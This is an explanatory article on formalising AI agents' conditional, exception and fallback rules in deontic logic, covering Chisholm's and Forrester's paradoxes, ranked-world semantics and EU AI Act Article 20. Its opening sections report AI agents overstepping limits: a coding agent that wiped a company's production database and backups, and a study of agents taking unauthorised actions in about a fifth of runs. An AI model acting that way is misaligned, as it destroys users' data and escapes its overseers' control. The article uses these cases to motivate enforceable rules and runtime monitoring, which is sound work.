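# Encoding conditional and fallback rules for AI agents in formal specifications

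## What rules for AI agents say, and what a formal version must preserve

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and uses other software to do it. Its developers give it rules: duties, bans, conditions under which a ban lapses, and instructions for what to do after it has broken a rule. A formal specification states such rules in a language with exact syntax and meaning, so that a program can evaluate them. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published one of the first serious logics of obligation in 1951. Logicians have argued over the logics derived from it ever since, largely because of rules that apply after someone has broken another rule.

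### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "delete this table", and the software around it carries out the request and returns a tool result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system whose model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) has observation tools, which report part of the environment's state, and action tools, which change it. It perceives the environment only through these tools. An agent can therefore act on a condition like "if records are missing" only when a tool result has shown that records are missing.

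A trace is the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces in a run. For example, an agent that looks after a company's customer data might receive a request to free up storage, list the tables, delete one, receive a confirmation, and report back to the user. A simple list is enough for one agent working alone, but when several agents work at once, there may be no single order of events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) therefore orders two events only where the earlier one may have influenced the later one.

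### Why developers do not leave the rules in the prompt

Developers usually put an agent's rules in its prompt, the text the model reads as it works, where nothing outside the model enforces them. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

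HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reproduces the agent's rule against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user explicitly requests them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the agent as writing afterwards, "I violated every principle I was given", but a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence about the cause. The wording of the rule is more informative. The agent destroyed the database with one call to the hosting provider's interface, which the rule did not literally forbid because it covered only git commands, although its purpose plainly extended to that call.

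Milder overstepping is common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran 286 tasks on four recent models in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. They left the unauthorised route technically open in every run, on the principle that being able to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than in response to planted malicious instructions. Users granted authority in plain language, so the 19.2% includes cases where agents misread limits as well as cases where they disobeyed them.

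Palumbo and colleagues compared prompt rules with enforced ones. In 15 trials of a multi-agent system for monitoring drug safety, agents that had only prompt instructions made 40 unauthorised accesses to the US drug regulator's data. The count fell to zero when the researchers wrote the access policy in a formal language and added a runtime monitor, a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the rules and can block it. Most of that gain comes from the blocking, but a program can only enforce a rule that it can evaluate. A formal language also lets developers check for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment.

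Enforcing rules does not make them right. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if a policy omits a condition, enforcement cannot recover the missing intent. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and call specification the bottleneck of the whole field.

### Six kinds of rule

An obligation requires something, a prohibition rules something out, and a permission allows something. Deontic logic is the logic of these notions, and its symbols for them are O, F and P. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, relates them in the usual way: a thing is forbidden when its absence is obligatory, and permitted when its absence is not obligatory.

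Policy languages need not adopt these links. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes one, AOPL, in which lacking permission to do something is not the same as having a duty not to do it. A carelessly written AOPL policy can oblige an agent to do something it has no permission to do.

A conditional rule applies only in certain circumstances. The conditional obligation O(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p. An exception is a condition under which a rule does not apply, so acting against the rule is not a violation. AOPL allows exceptions by separating strict rules from defeasible rules, which are overridden when a stronger rule or an exception applies.

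A fallback rule states what an agent must do once it has broken another rule, the primary rule. Logicians call it a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if you do not return the books by the due date, you must pay a fine.

### Four rules for a data-handling agent

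Suppose the customer-data agent works under these rules:

- R1: The agent must not delete production records, the live data that the business runs on. O(¬del)
- R2: If it has deleted none, it must not send a data-loss alert. O(¬alert | ¬del)
- R3: If it has deleted some, it must send the alert. O(alert | del)
- R4: It may delete production records if it has signed approval. P(del | appr)

The sign ¬ means "not". R2 exists because an alert starts a costly recovery, so a false alert wastes a lot of money and work. The formulas so far only restate the rules' wording in symbols. The bar is read as "given", but different logics define it differently.

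R4 is an exception to R1. An agent that deletes records with approval has broken nothing, though a formal language needs some way of letting R4 override R1, or the pair will forbid and permit the same deletion. One way is to merge them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has a generic rule of just this kind:

□∀a (destructive(a) → ♦approved(a))

At every point in the trace (□), any destructive action requires an approval at some earlier point (♦). The study treats this rule as a template that may need refining, for instance by tying the approval to a specific object and time window. Otherwise, last month's approval to clear a test table might count as approval to delete a customer table today.

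R3 cannot be merged into R1 in this way, because it leaves the ban unchanged. An agent that deletes records without approval has broken R1 and must now also send the alert, which does not undo the violation. The agent still may not delete the remaining records without approval.

A conditional duty is a fallback only if another rule forbids its condition, so readers can't tell from R3's wording alone that it is a fallback. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contains a policy that allows an agent to install software on a managed machine only if it accepts a duty to notify the chief information security officer. "If you install, notify" has the same grammar as "if you delete, alert", but the duty to notify arises because the installation was allowed.

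As worded, R3 therefore requires an alert after any deletion, including one that somebody approved. The company may want that, but more likely the alert would lead the recovery team to restore records that a manager had meant to erase. In that case, the developers should have written "if it has deleted some without approval".

An auditor reading the traces, with R3 exactly as it stands, should reach these verdicts:

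| What happened | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| No deletion, no alert | None |
| No deletion, alert sent | R2 |
| Deletion without approval, alert sent | R1 |
| Deletion without approval, no alert | R1 and R3 |
| Deletion with approval, alert sent | None |
| Deletion with approval, no alert | R3 |

Suppose an engineer encodes R3 as an exception, so that deletion is forbidden unless an alert follows. The third row then shows no violation. An agent held to this version may delete anything as long as it sends an alert afterward, and an auditor who counts violations will find none. The opposite mistake, treating R4 as a fallback, records properly approved deletions as violations. In both cases, the agent may behave exactly as before even though the verdict on its behavior changes.

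### Five tests for an encoding

In 2002, the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones set out requirements for any adequate formal treatment of fallback rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine of them, and five tests based on that list are enough to judge an encoding of R1 to R4.

1. The rules are consistent: no contradiction follows from them, even when the agent has in fact deleted records. Meyer and colleagues give a nearly identical set. There should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is none, there should be no warning; there is an error. Nobody has trouble understanding this, but the simplest logic of obligation cannot represent it without either a contradiction or a redundant rule, a difficulty that goes back to a puzzle known as Chisholm's paradox.
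2. None of the rules follows from the others. If the formal R3 turned out to be a consequence of R1, it would add nothing to R1, whereas the written R3 plainly does.
3. The rules tell the agent what to do after a violation. From R3 and the fact of a deletion there should follow a plain duty to send the alert. Logicians call this step, from a conditional duty to an unconditional one, detachment. The checking engine in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* performs a practical version of it: given what the agent has observed and what it proposes to do, the engine works out which further actions the policy still requires.
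4. The violation stays on record. Meyer and colleagues use the example of a library, which cannot force borrowers to return books within three weeks and so needs a system that can represent late ones. Their logic marks the breach with a special symbol, and a second rule attaches a two-dollar fine to that symbol.
5. Nothing unwanted follows. The standard specimen is the "pragmatic oddity", in which the formal rules yield a duty to keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it. For the data agent this would be a duty to delete nothing and send the data-loss alert, the very combination that R2 forbids.

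An encoding can pass one of these tests by failing another. If R1 stops applying once the agent has deleted something, the encoding contains no contradiction, but it also fails to record the violation.

The fifth test is also the hardest to automate. It fails when the formal rules imply a conclusion that the people who wrote them would reject, which is called an unintended derivation. A program can check whether a given conclusion follows from the rules, but someone has to think of the conclusion first.

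### The same pattern in the EU AI Act

Legislators write fallback rules too. Article 20 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system it has put on the market does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, the firms that use it (European Commission, *Article 20*, including the 2026 amendments). The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

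*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) surveys the Act for the kinds of statement that a formal version would have to express. Obligations appear as "shall", prohibitions as "shall not", and permissions as "may" or "is empowered to". The Act also contains exceptions like R4. Article 5 bans police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places "unless and in so far as" the use is strictly necessary for listed purposes.

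Article 20 matches the other three rules. Lawniczak and Benzmüller set it out in four lines, the first three of which correspond to R1, R3 and R2 respectively: high-risk systems ought to comply; if one does not, its provider ought to take corrective action; if one does comply, its provider must not take corrective action; and this system does not comply.

The third line is doubtful. According to a footnote, "need not" may be the better reading, in which case the line imposes no duty. The Act gives no evident reason to forbid a provider from improving a system that already complies, whereas R2 has a reason for its prohibition, the harm a false alert would do.

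Article 20 also depends on what the provider believes. If a system is defective but the provider has no reason to suspect it, the provider has broken the primary rule but does not yet owe corrective action. If the provider reasonably but wrongly doubts a sound system, it owes corrective action without having broken any rule. R3 instead depends on whether the deletion happened. If the delete call removed the records but returned an error message, the agent would owe an alert and have no way of knowing it.

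Lawniczak and Benzmüller then encoded a version of the example in a proof assistant, using a logic by Carmo and Jones that has a built-in conditional obligation. In this version, the fallback duty is to inform the competent authority, and the third line forbids reporting non-compliance where there is none, much as R2 forbids a false alert. The software found a model in which all the lines hold, which shows they are consistent, and it derived the duty to inform. They also checked for absurd results by testing whether a duty to kill everyone followed, and the software found a counterexample.

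Even so, the encoded duty is broader than the one in the Act. Article 20 requires providers to inform the authorities only if the system presents a risk and the provider becomes aware of it, and the encoding omits this condition. That simplification is fair in a worked example, but it would be an error in a compliance tool, and the consistency check would not have caught it.

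## How the simplest logic of obligation turns fallback rules into contradictions

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds a single operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". It is a tidied version of the system von Wright published in 1951 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the most cited and most studied logic of obligation. SDL handles a plain ban such as R1 well, but it produces a contradiction when R1, R2 and R3 are combined with the fact that the agent has deleted something.

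### Axioms and ideal worlds

O applies to a whole sentence, so O(¬del) means that it ought to be the case that the agent deletes no production records. P(del) is short for ¬O(¬del). The arrow in p → q is the "if" of propositional logic, which is false only when p is true and q is false. So p → q is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true, and this causes much of the trouble below.

SDL has three principles of its own:

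- Distribution: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its condition is obligatory, so is its consequent.
- No conflicting duties: O(p) → ¬O(¬p).
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then O(p) is a theorem too.

Necessitation makes it obligatory that the agent either deletes or doesn't delete, a duty that nobody can break. Logicians accept this mainly for convenience. But necessitation and distribution together produce a more substantive rule called inheritance, which says that whatever follows logically from a duty is itself a duty. If logic proves p → q, necessitation gives O(p → q), and distribution turns that into O(p) → O(q). A similar proof gives aggregation, which lets us derive O(p ∧ q) from O(p) and O(q), where ∧ means "and".

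The logic defines obligation and permission in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in the first world happens. O(p) is true in a world if p holds in all its ideal worlds, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. Every world must have at least one ideal world, which rules out conflicting duties because no world contains both an alert and no alert.

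The actual world need not be ideal, so O(¬del) and del can both be true, and together they represent a violation. SDL therefore behaves as an auditor would want when R1 is the only rule.

Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently rewrote the logic without a basic O. Anderson used a special symbol for a violation and defined p as obligatory if its absence necessarily brings about a violation. The library system of Meyer and colleagues marks an overdue book with a symbol descended from his. Programmers can conveniently treat the symbol as a flag, but the rewritten logic keeps every theorem of SDL, along with the paradoxes.

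### The contradiction, line by line

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard counterexample in 1963. It consists of four statements. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. R1, R2 and R3, together with the fact that a deletion occurs, have the same structure.

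SDL has no bar for "given", so an engineer has to rebuild R2 and R3 from O and the arrow. Chisholm's wording suggests putting O in front of the whole conditional in R2 and after the arrow in R3:

1. O(¬del) (this is R1)
2. O(¬del → ¬alert) (R2)
3. del → O(alert) (R3)
4. del (the agent has deleted records)
5. O(¬alert) (from 1 and 2, by distribution)
6. O(alert) (from 3 and 4, by ordinary logic)
7. ¬O(¬alert) (from 6, because duties cannot conflict)

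Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

The contradiction disappears if line 4 is removed. The three rules are consistent by themselves, but together they imply that the agent has deleted nothing, because line 3 would create a duty to alert if it had, and line 5 rules out that duty. A developer who tests only the rules before deployment will therefore miss the mistake. The contradiction appears at the first violation, the one situation R3 was written for, so a useful test has to include the violation among its premises.

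R4 causes a similar problem. Its natural translation is appr → P(del), which is short for appr → ¬O(¬del). Together with R1, this implies ¬appr, meaning that nobody has signed an approval. Merging R4 into R1 as ¬appr → O(¬del) avoids this, but SDL provides no way to keep the two rules separate and have one override the other.

### Moving the O

Putting O somewhere else doesn't solve the problem. There are only four combinations of placements, and *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) checks them for consistency and independence, the first two of the five tests above. Each combination fails one test or the other.

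| R2 | R3 | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬del → ¬alert) | del → O(alert) | Contradiction |
| O(¬del → ¬alert) | O(del → alert) | R3 follows from R1; the agent has a duty not to alert |
| ¬del → O(¬alert) | del → O(alert) | R2 follows from the deletion; the agent has a duty to alert |
| ¬del → O(¬alert) | O(del → alert) | R2 follows from the deletion and R3 from R1; no duty either way |

O(del → alert) follows from O(¬del) because a conditional is automatically true when its condition is false. Under R1, no ideal world contains a deletion, so "if del, then alert" is true in every ideal world and R3 adds nothing to R1.

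An engineer who writes R3 as O(del → alert) has, without knowing it, an equally good proof of O(del → ¬alert), a rule to send no alert after a deletion. Hilpinen and McNamara, in a historical survey of deontic logic, trace the general problem to Arthur Prior, who showed that on this reading of conditional duties, doing anything forbidden commits a person to everything. The second row of the table is worse because R1 and R2 still produce O(¬alert), so an agent that deletes records and then sends an alert violates a duty by sending it.

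The third row is the best candidate for a solution. It resembles ordinary program code, with one branch for a deletion and one for no deletion, and it yields the duty to alert when the agent needs it. Its redundancy is also less damaging, because R2 follows from the fact that a deletion occurred rather than from another rule. Van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, reports that the philosopher James Tomberlin thought the demand for independence begged the question against this kind of encoding. A stronger conditional removes the redundancy anyway. *On Chisholm's paradox* describes this proposal, which keeps the plain O but replaces the arrow with an "if" that is not automatically true when its condition is false.

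Two difficulties remain. The first is the pragmatic oddity. R1 still gives O(¬del) and R3 now gives O(alert), so aggregation produces O(¬del ∧ alert). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that solutions using a stronger conditional generally have this problem too. The second difficulty affects planning. Before acting, the agent should be able to derive from R1 and R2 that full compliance means deleting nothing and sending no alert. In the third row, it cannot derive the part about the alert from its duties alone and has to wait until "no deletion" is an established fact.

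Two kinds of detachment underlie the four combinations. Line 5 of the contradiction used deontic detachment, which starts from an obligatory condition, and line 6 used factual detachment, which starts from a true one. Both are natural ways to reason about rules, but Loewer and Belzer point out that no consistent extension of SDL can have both without restriction.

Rearranging the symbols can't help, because once R1 is in force the ideal worlds contain no deletions, and so hold no information about which response to a deletion is better. Van der Torre quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who concluded that "a mere division of worlds into the ideal and the less-than-ideal" was not enough. Most logicians came to treat O(q | p) as a basic operator, and many gave it a meaning by ranking the worlds.

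### Duties that nobody wrote

A set of rules can be consistent in SDL and still imply things its authors would reject. Inheritance is usually involved.

In 1941 Alf Ross noticed that a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, since "mail or burn" follows from "mail". Likewise, the data agent's duty to report an incident implies a duty to report it or hide it. An agent that hides the incident complies with the derived duty but breaks the original one.

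Many logicians are not troubled by this. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attribute the oddness to a convention of conversation that people make the strongest statement they are in a position to make. Someone who knows that the letter must be mailed would mislead others by telling them to mail or burn it. Hector-Neri Castañeda added that the same holds for plain facts, because "he mailed it" implies "he mailed it or burned it", and nobody blames logic for that. This is a good defence of the inference, but it is less help to a developer whose software lists the agent's duties or gives credit for each one met, because the convention doesn't apply to a program. The logic derives endless weaker duties from every real one, and some of them reward the wrong behaviour, such as burning the letter.

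Permissions behave the same way. If the agent may archive a table, SDL implies that it may archive it or delete it. In English, "you may archive it or delete it" gives the agent a choice, whereas P(archive ∨ delete), with ∨ for "or", means only that at least one is allowed. Von Wright suggested that these are two concepts of permission with different logics. An engineer who translates the English sentence directly as this formula therefore grants less than the policy's author intended.

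Rules for responding to incidents run into the Good Samaritan paradox, which Prior published in 1958. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. The logic reads this as saying it ought to be that Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed, so it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. In the same way, a duty to restore deleted records yields a duty that the records be deleted. Lennart Åqvist found a variant about knowledge. If the security team ought to know that an agent has deleted records, then an agent ought to have deleted records, because people can only know what is true.

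The usual reply is that these duties are really conditional. The rule should be read as "if someone has been robbed, help them", with the robbery in the condition, outside the O. This reading is reasonable, but it turns the Good Samaritan into a fallback rule, which SDL cannot handle either.

James Forrester's 1984 paradox shows that even a simple fallback rule can lead to a contradiction. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. The equivalent for the data agent is a rule a careful administrator might well write: "Don't delete production records, but if you delete them, delete them with a backup."

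1. O(¬del)
2. del → O(del ∧ backup)
3. del
4. O(del ∧ backup) (from 2 and 3)
5. O(del) (from 4, by inheritance)

The agent now has a duty to delete the records and a duty not to delete them. Forrester's contradiction needs only one conditional rule, which was meant to limit the damage, whereas Chisholm's needed two with opposite requirements.

### Where to stop Forrester's argument

Forrester's own argument is slightly longer, and one of its steps is much weaker than the rest. In *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Joaquin (2023) writes the argument's second rule as O(del → (del ∧ backup)) and moves the O inward using the principle O(p → q) → (p → O(q)). Joaquin lists this among the standard principles of deontic logic, but it isn't a theorem of SDL. Necessitation gives O(p → p), so adding the principle would let us derive p → O(p). Whatever happens would then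 be obligatory, and no agent could ever break a rule. The five-line version above, which is essentially van der Torre's, puts O after the arrow from the start, so the paradox remains even if we reject the principle.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1985 that the paradox rests on a mistake about the scope of the duty. Once a murder is going to happen, its gentleness is obligatory, but the murder itself should stay outside the O. For the data agent, the rule becomes del → O(backup). The agent then has a duty to make a backup and a duty not to delete, which don't conflict. Aggregation still combines them into a duty to back up the records and not delete them, which is odd but harmless.

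Forrester chose his example to block this reply. The Good Samaritan's help is a separate act from the robbery, whereas murdering gently is itself murder. Similarly, a backup is normally a separate tool call, so the developer can write a separate duty for it. But in the rule "if you delete, use the recoverable mode", the mode is a setting on the delete call and can't be carried out separately. The developer could try to say that this particular call ought to be recoverable. In SDL, however, that means the call is recoverable in every ideal world, and the ideal worlds contain no delete calls.

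The engineer might also use a single unanalysed symbol, softdel, for recoverable deletion. Forrester's argument depends on what *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986) calls adverbial detachment, the step from doing something in a certain manner to doing it. If nothing in the specification connects softdel to del, this step fails and the contradiction disappears, but R1 no longer forbids recoverable deletion.

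Joaquin's own solution is to apply O to commands rather than to descriptions of actions. Joaquin argues that although "Smith murders Jones gently" implies "Smith murders Jones", this is a fact about descriptions, and no principle leads from facts to duties. But the disputed step infers a further duty from the duty to murder gently, not from facts alone. Joaquin acknowledges that there is no consensus on which proposed solution is right.

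Forrester suspected that inheritance was the source of his paradox. Dropping it would resolve his paradox, Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan paradox, but not Chisholm's contradiction, whose derivation uses distribution but not inheritance.

Sinnott-Armstrong objected that ordinary reasoning depends on inheritance. If he has to mow and water someone's grass, he has to mow it. He added that any substitute that preserved such inferences would be complicated. Bans are an even better reason to keep inheritance. "The agent does not delete" implies "the agent does not delete with a backup", so inheritance extends R1 to deletion with a backup, at night or at a user's request. Without it, a ban on deletion would not settle whether any particular way of deleting was forbidden, which would be a serious gap in a safety rule.

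Some logicians have looked for a replacement for the principle that keeps its good inferences. Sven Ove Hansson based one on the idea that anything worse than something wrong is itself wrong. The matter is still unsettled. *Inheritance* (Blumberg and Hawthorne 2023) argues that one observation about "ought" counts against the principle while another strongly supports it, and that existing theories don't reconcile the two.

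### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a contradiction in a rule set also produces obligations unrelated to the rules that caused it. For example, lines 5 and 7 of Chisholm's derivation are O(¬alert) and ¬O(¬alert). If "wipe" stands for wiping the audit log, then O(¬alert) implies that either O(¬alert) or O(wipe) is true, because "or" requires only one side to be true. But ¬O(¬alert) rules out the left side, so O(wipe) follows.

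The rules don't mention the audit log. The same argument proves O(¬wipe), P(wipe) and every other sentence in the language. Software that answers questions by searching for a proof could then confirm that any action is obligatory, forbidden and permitted.

Line 7 depends on the axiom against conflicting duties, which some philosophers reject because people do make incompatible promises. Without the axiom, O(alert) and O(¬alert) are no longer a formal contradiction, but the result is almost as bad. Aggregation combines them into O(alert ∧ ¬alert), an obligation to do the impossible. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by inheritance everything is obligatory, including wiping the log. Hilpinen and McNamara call this deontic explosion.

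One could restrict aggregation instead, so that it combines two duties only if the agent could fulfil both. That would block O(alert ∧ ¬alert). Van der Torre showed that it isn't enough, and Hilpinen and McNamara reconstruct the proof. Applied to the data agent, it goes like this:

1. O(alert) and O(¬alert) (the conflict)
2. O(alert ∨ wipe) (from O(alert), by inheritance)
3. O((alert ∨ wipe) ∧ ¬alert) (from 2 and O(¬alert), which the agent can fulfil together by staying silent and wiping the log)
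4. O(wipe) (from 3, by inheritance)

Line 2 is Ross's paradox. The agent can satisfy "report it or hide it" by reporting, so the obligation seems harmless until another duty forbids reporting. Hiding is then the only option left, and the logic makes it obligatory.

Dropping aggregation prevents the explosion, but it also blocks inferences that people rely on. Suppose the agent must notify either the owner of a table or the security team, and must not notify the owner, who is under investigation. It must then notify the security team, but deriving that duty requires aggregation. Bas van Fraassen raised this difficulty in 1973 with the example of a duty to honour one's father or one's mother. Dropping aggregation also affects duties unrelated to the conflict, so two clashing rules about alerts could keep the agent from working out whom to notify about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia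 of Philosophy describes a more selective remedy, adaptive logics, which generally keep the principles of SDL and suspend them only for the duties that conflict.

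## Ranking outcomes from best to worst

A logic needs at least three grades of world, rather than SDL's two, to treat the alert as the better response to a deletion. Bengt Hansson proposed a logic that ranks worlds in a 1969 paper, and David Lewis developed the idea in 1974. Logicians call such systems dyadic because their operator O takes two arguments, a duty and the circumstances in which it holds.

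### The best worlds where the condition holds

In the Hansson-Lewis account, O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. Worlds where p is false don't affect this, even if they are better. A plain duty O(q) has a condition that is always true, so q must hold in the best worlds of all, as in SDL. P(q | p) is true if q holds in at least one of the best p-worlds.

With del and alert there are four kinds of world, and this ranking satisfies R1, R2 and R3:

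| Rank | World |
|---|---|
| 0 (best) | No deletion, no alert |
| 1 | No deletion, false alert |
| 2 | Deletion, alert |
| 3 (worst) | Deletion, no alert |

R1 holds because the best of the four worlds has no deletion. R2 holds because the better of the two worlds without a deletion has no alert. R3 holds because the better of the two worlds with a deletion has an alert.

If the agent has deleted records, the actual world is at rank 2 or 3. This creates no contradiction, because the ranking hasn't changed. The gap between the actual world and rank 0 still represents the violation. The rules are also independent. Swapping ranks 0 and 1 breaks only R2, swapping ranks 2 and 3 breaks only R3, and moving both deletion worlds to the top breaks only R1.

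However, R1 to R3 don't fix the whole ranking. The false alert can go anywhere below first place, even below a silent deletion. This matters when an agent's delete call returns an error and the agent can't tell whether the records are gone. It then has to weigh a possible false alert against a possible silent deletion, and the rules don't settle which is worse.

The ranking also handles Forrester's paradox. "If you delete, use the recoverable mode" is true if the best deletion worlds use that mode, which is compatible with R1. However, O(p | p) is true for every possible p, which has the odd result that if the agent deletes, it ought to delete. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, consider this harmless because it means only that the best deletion worlds contain a deletion, and no world could violate it. Others still treat it as a problem to solve.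 Rossi and Sprenger (2025), for example, use an "if" with three truth values.

### From a conditional duty to a plain one

After a deletion, the agent needs a plain duty to send the alert. The two kinds of detachment look like this with the new operator:

- Deontic detachment: from O(¬alert | ¬del) and O(¬del), infer O(¬alert).
- Factual detachment: from O(alert | del) and del, infer O(alert).

Deontic detachment is valid in a ranking. If none of the best worlds contains a deletion, then the best worlds overall are also the best no-deletion worlds, so whatever holds in all the best no-deletion worlds holds in all the best worlds. Factual detachment is invalid, because a deletion in the actual world doesn't change which worlds are best. Adding it as an unrestricted rule would bring back Chisholm's contradiction, because the agent would have both O(¬alert) and O(alert).

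Prakken and Sergot show that the account allows a restricted version, which they call strong factual detachment. It requires p to be settled, meaning p holds in every world still open to the agent. Before the delete call, all four worlds are open and the best one has no alert. Afterwards, only the worlds ranked 2 and 3 remain open, and the better of them has an alert, so O(alert) follows.

O(¬del) then becomes false, because every open world contains a deletion. A program that lists only the duties now in force would therefore show nothing about R1. Prakken and Sergot point to a logic by Job van Eck that attaches times to duties, so that "at 9:00 the agent ought not to delete" stays true at 9:05. Times don't help with the recoverable-mode rule, where a single call both breaks the ban and either follows or breaks the fallback. While the call is avoidable, it isn't settled whether the agent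 will break the ban or follow the fallback, and the call settles both at once.

A program that applies strong factual detachment should take its settled facts from tool results, not from the agent's stated intentions. In Prakken and Sergot's view, someone who has decided to kill still has a duty not to. By the same reasoning, an agent's plan to delete records shouldn't count as a settled deletion, or the agent could escape R1 by committing itself to breaking it.

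### Duties that don't carry over

In a ranking, O(q | p) doesn't imply O(q | p ∧ r). The p-worlds where r also holds may all rank below the best p-worlds, and among them, those without q may rank highest. R1 to R3 depend on this, because R1 and R2 together give O(¬alert), which would conflict with R3 if it carried over to deletions.

Lewis's ranking only partly handles exceptions. Although a ranking needn't extend the ban on deletion to approved deletions, Lewis assumed that any two worlds can be compared, and under that assumption a plain duty carries over to any circumstance that is itself permitted. So if managers may sign approvals, R1 gives O(¬del | appr), which contradicts R4. Equivalently, R1 and R4 together imply O(¬appr), an unintended duty that nobody sign an approval. The result in SDL was worse, since there the two rules implied that nobody had signed one.

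Writing R1 as O(¬del | ¬appr) avoids this problem. Allowing some worlds to be incomparable also avoids it, and Prakken and Sergot prefer to allow this for other reasons. They also think it is a mistake to read Hansson-Lewis conditionals as rules with exceptions. A rule with exceptions should yield an unconditional duty whenever its condition is true and nothing overrides it, but a ranking doesn't support that inference.

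The larger problem is that some conclusions people want no longer follow. Suppose the company adds a ban on leaking customer data, O(¬leak). The best world now has no deletion and no leak. The two bans still allow a ranking that puts "deletion with a leak" above "deletion without a leak", so O(¬leak | del) doesn't follow. Under this logic, an agent that has broken one rule has no duty to keep the others. Prakken and Sergot give the example of someone who misses a neighbour's birthday party and still has to pay their taxes.

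They had hoped to find a principle that would carry a duty into narrower circumstances unrelated to it. The principle would apply when the agent can still comply in those circumstances and breaking the duty doesn't by itself bring them about. They then proved that this principle can't work. The circumstance that the agent has broken exactly one of the two bans meets both conditions for the ban on deletion. The agent can still comply by leaking instead, and deleting doesn't by itself put it in this circumstance, since it might also leak. The same holds for the ban on leaking. Both bans therefore carry over, so the best worlds in which the agent has broken exactly one ban would have to be worlds in which it has broken neither, which is impossible. No Hansson-Lewis logic with this principle could have two independent duties.

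The proposed repair ranks worlds using only the rules that people have explicitly written, not the duties that follow from them. A world that breaks fewer written rules ranks higher, and rules for more general circumstances take precedence over rules for narrower ones. A deletion without a leak now ranks above a deletion with one, so O(¬leak | del) follows.

Under the repair, which Prakken and Sergot only sketch, writing down a rule that a set already implies can make the set inconsistent. "Don't delete" and "if you delete, use the recoverable mode" are consistent, and the first implies "don't make recoverable deletions". If a developer also writes out that implied ban, the set becomes inconsistent, because the written ban now applies to deletions and contradicts the fallback. Prakken and Sergot make the same point with a rule against dogs, a rule that any dog must be a poodle, and a rule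 against poodles. This result is sensible, since someone who specifically bans poodles presumably intends that ban. But it also means that a tool for tidying policies can't safely add or remove a rule just because it follows from another.

Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) take a related approach in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*. A CP-net compactly records preferences that hold when everything else is equal. Read this way, R1 means that not deleting is better than deleting when the alert is the same in both cases. A false alert without a deletion therefore ranks above a deletion with an alert, which fixes the order of ranks 1 and 2 that the Hansson-Lewis reading left open. The result is exactly the ranking in the table. A ban on leaking, read the same way, also still applies after a deletion.

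CP-nets also save a lot of writing, since five yes-or-no features already produce 32 worlds. But the company has to accept every comparison that "everything else equal" implies. If a false alert would be worse than losing the records, this encoding of R1 is wrong.

### Carmo and Jones's contexts

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose requirements the five tests are based on, started from settled facts instead of a ranking. From 1997 to 2022 they published a series of systems built around a function called ob. The function takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and gives the propositions that are obligatory in it.

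*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) sets out the 2013 system and shows how to run it in existing theorem provers. Each world has a set of "actual versions", roughly the worlds still open, and a larger set of "potential versions", which includes worlds that were possible but no longer are. An agent has an actual duty to q if q is obligatory in the context of the actual versions and q is false in at least one of them. Primary duties are defined the same way, using the potential versions.

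After a deletion, the data agent's actual versions all contain a deletion, so its actual duty is to send the alert. Its potential versions still include worlds without a deletion, so it keeps a primary duty to delete nothing. The two duties use different operators and don't contradict each other, and the logic doesn't combine them, which blocks the pragmatic oddity. A violation occurs when a primary duty holds and the agent has broken it.

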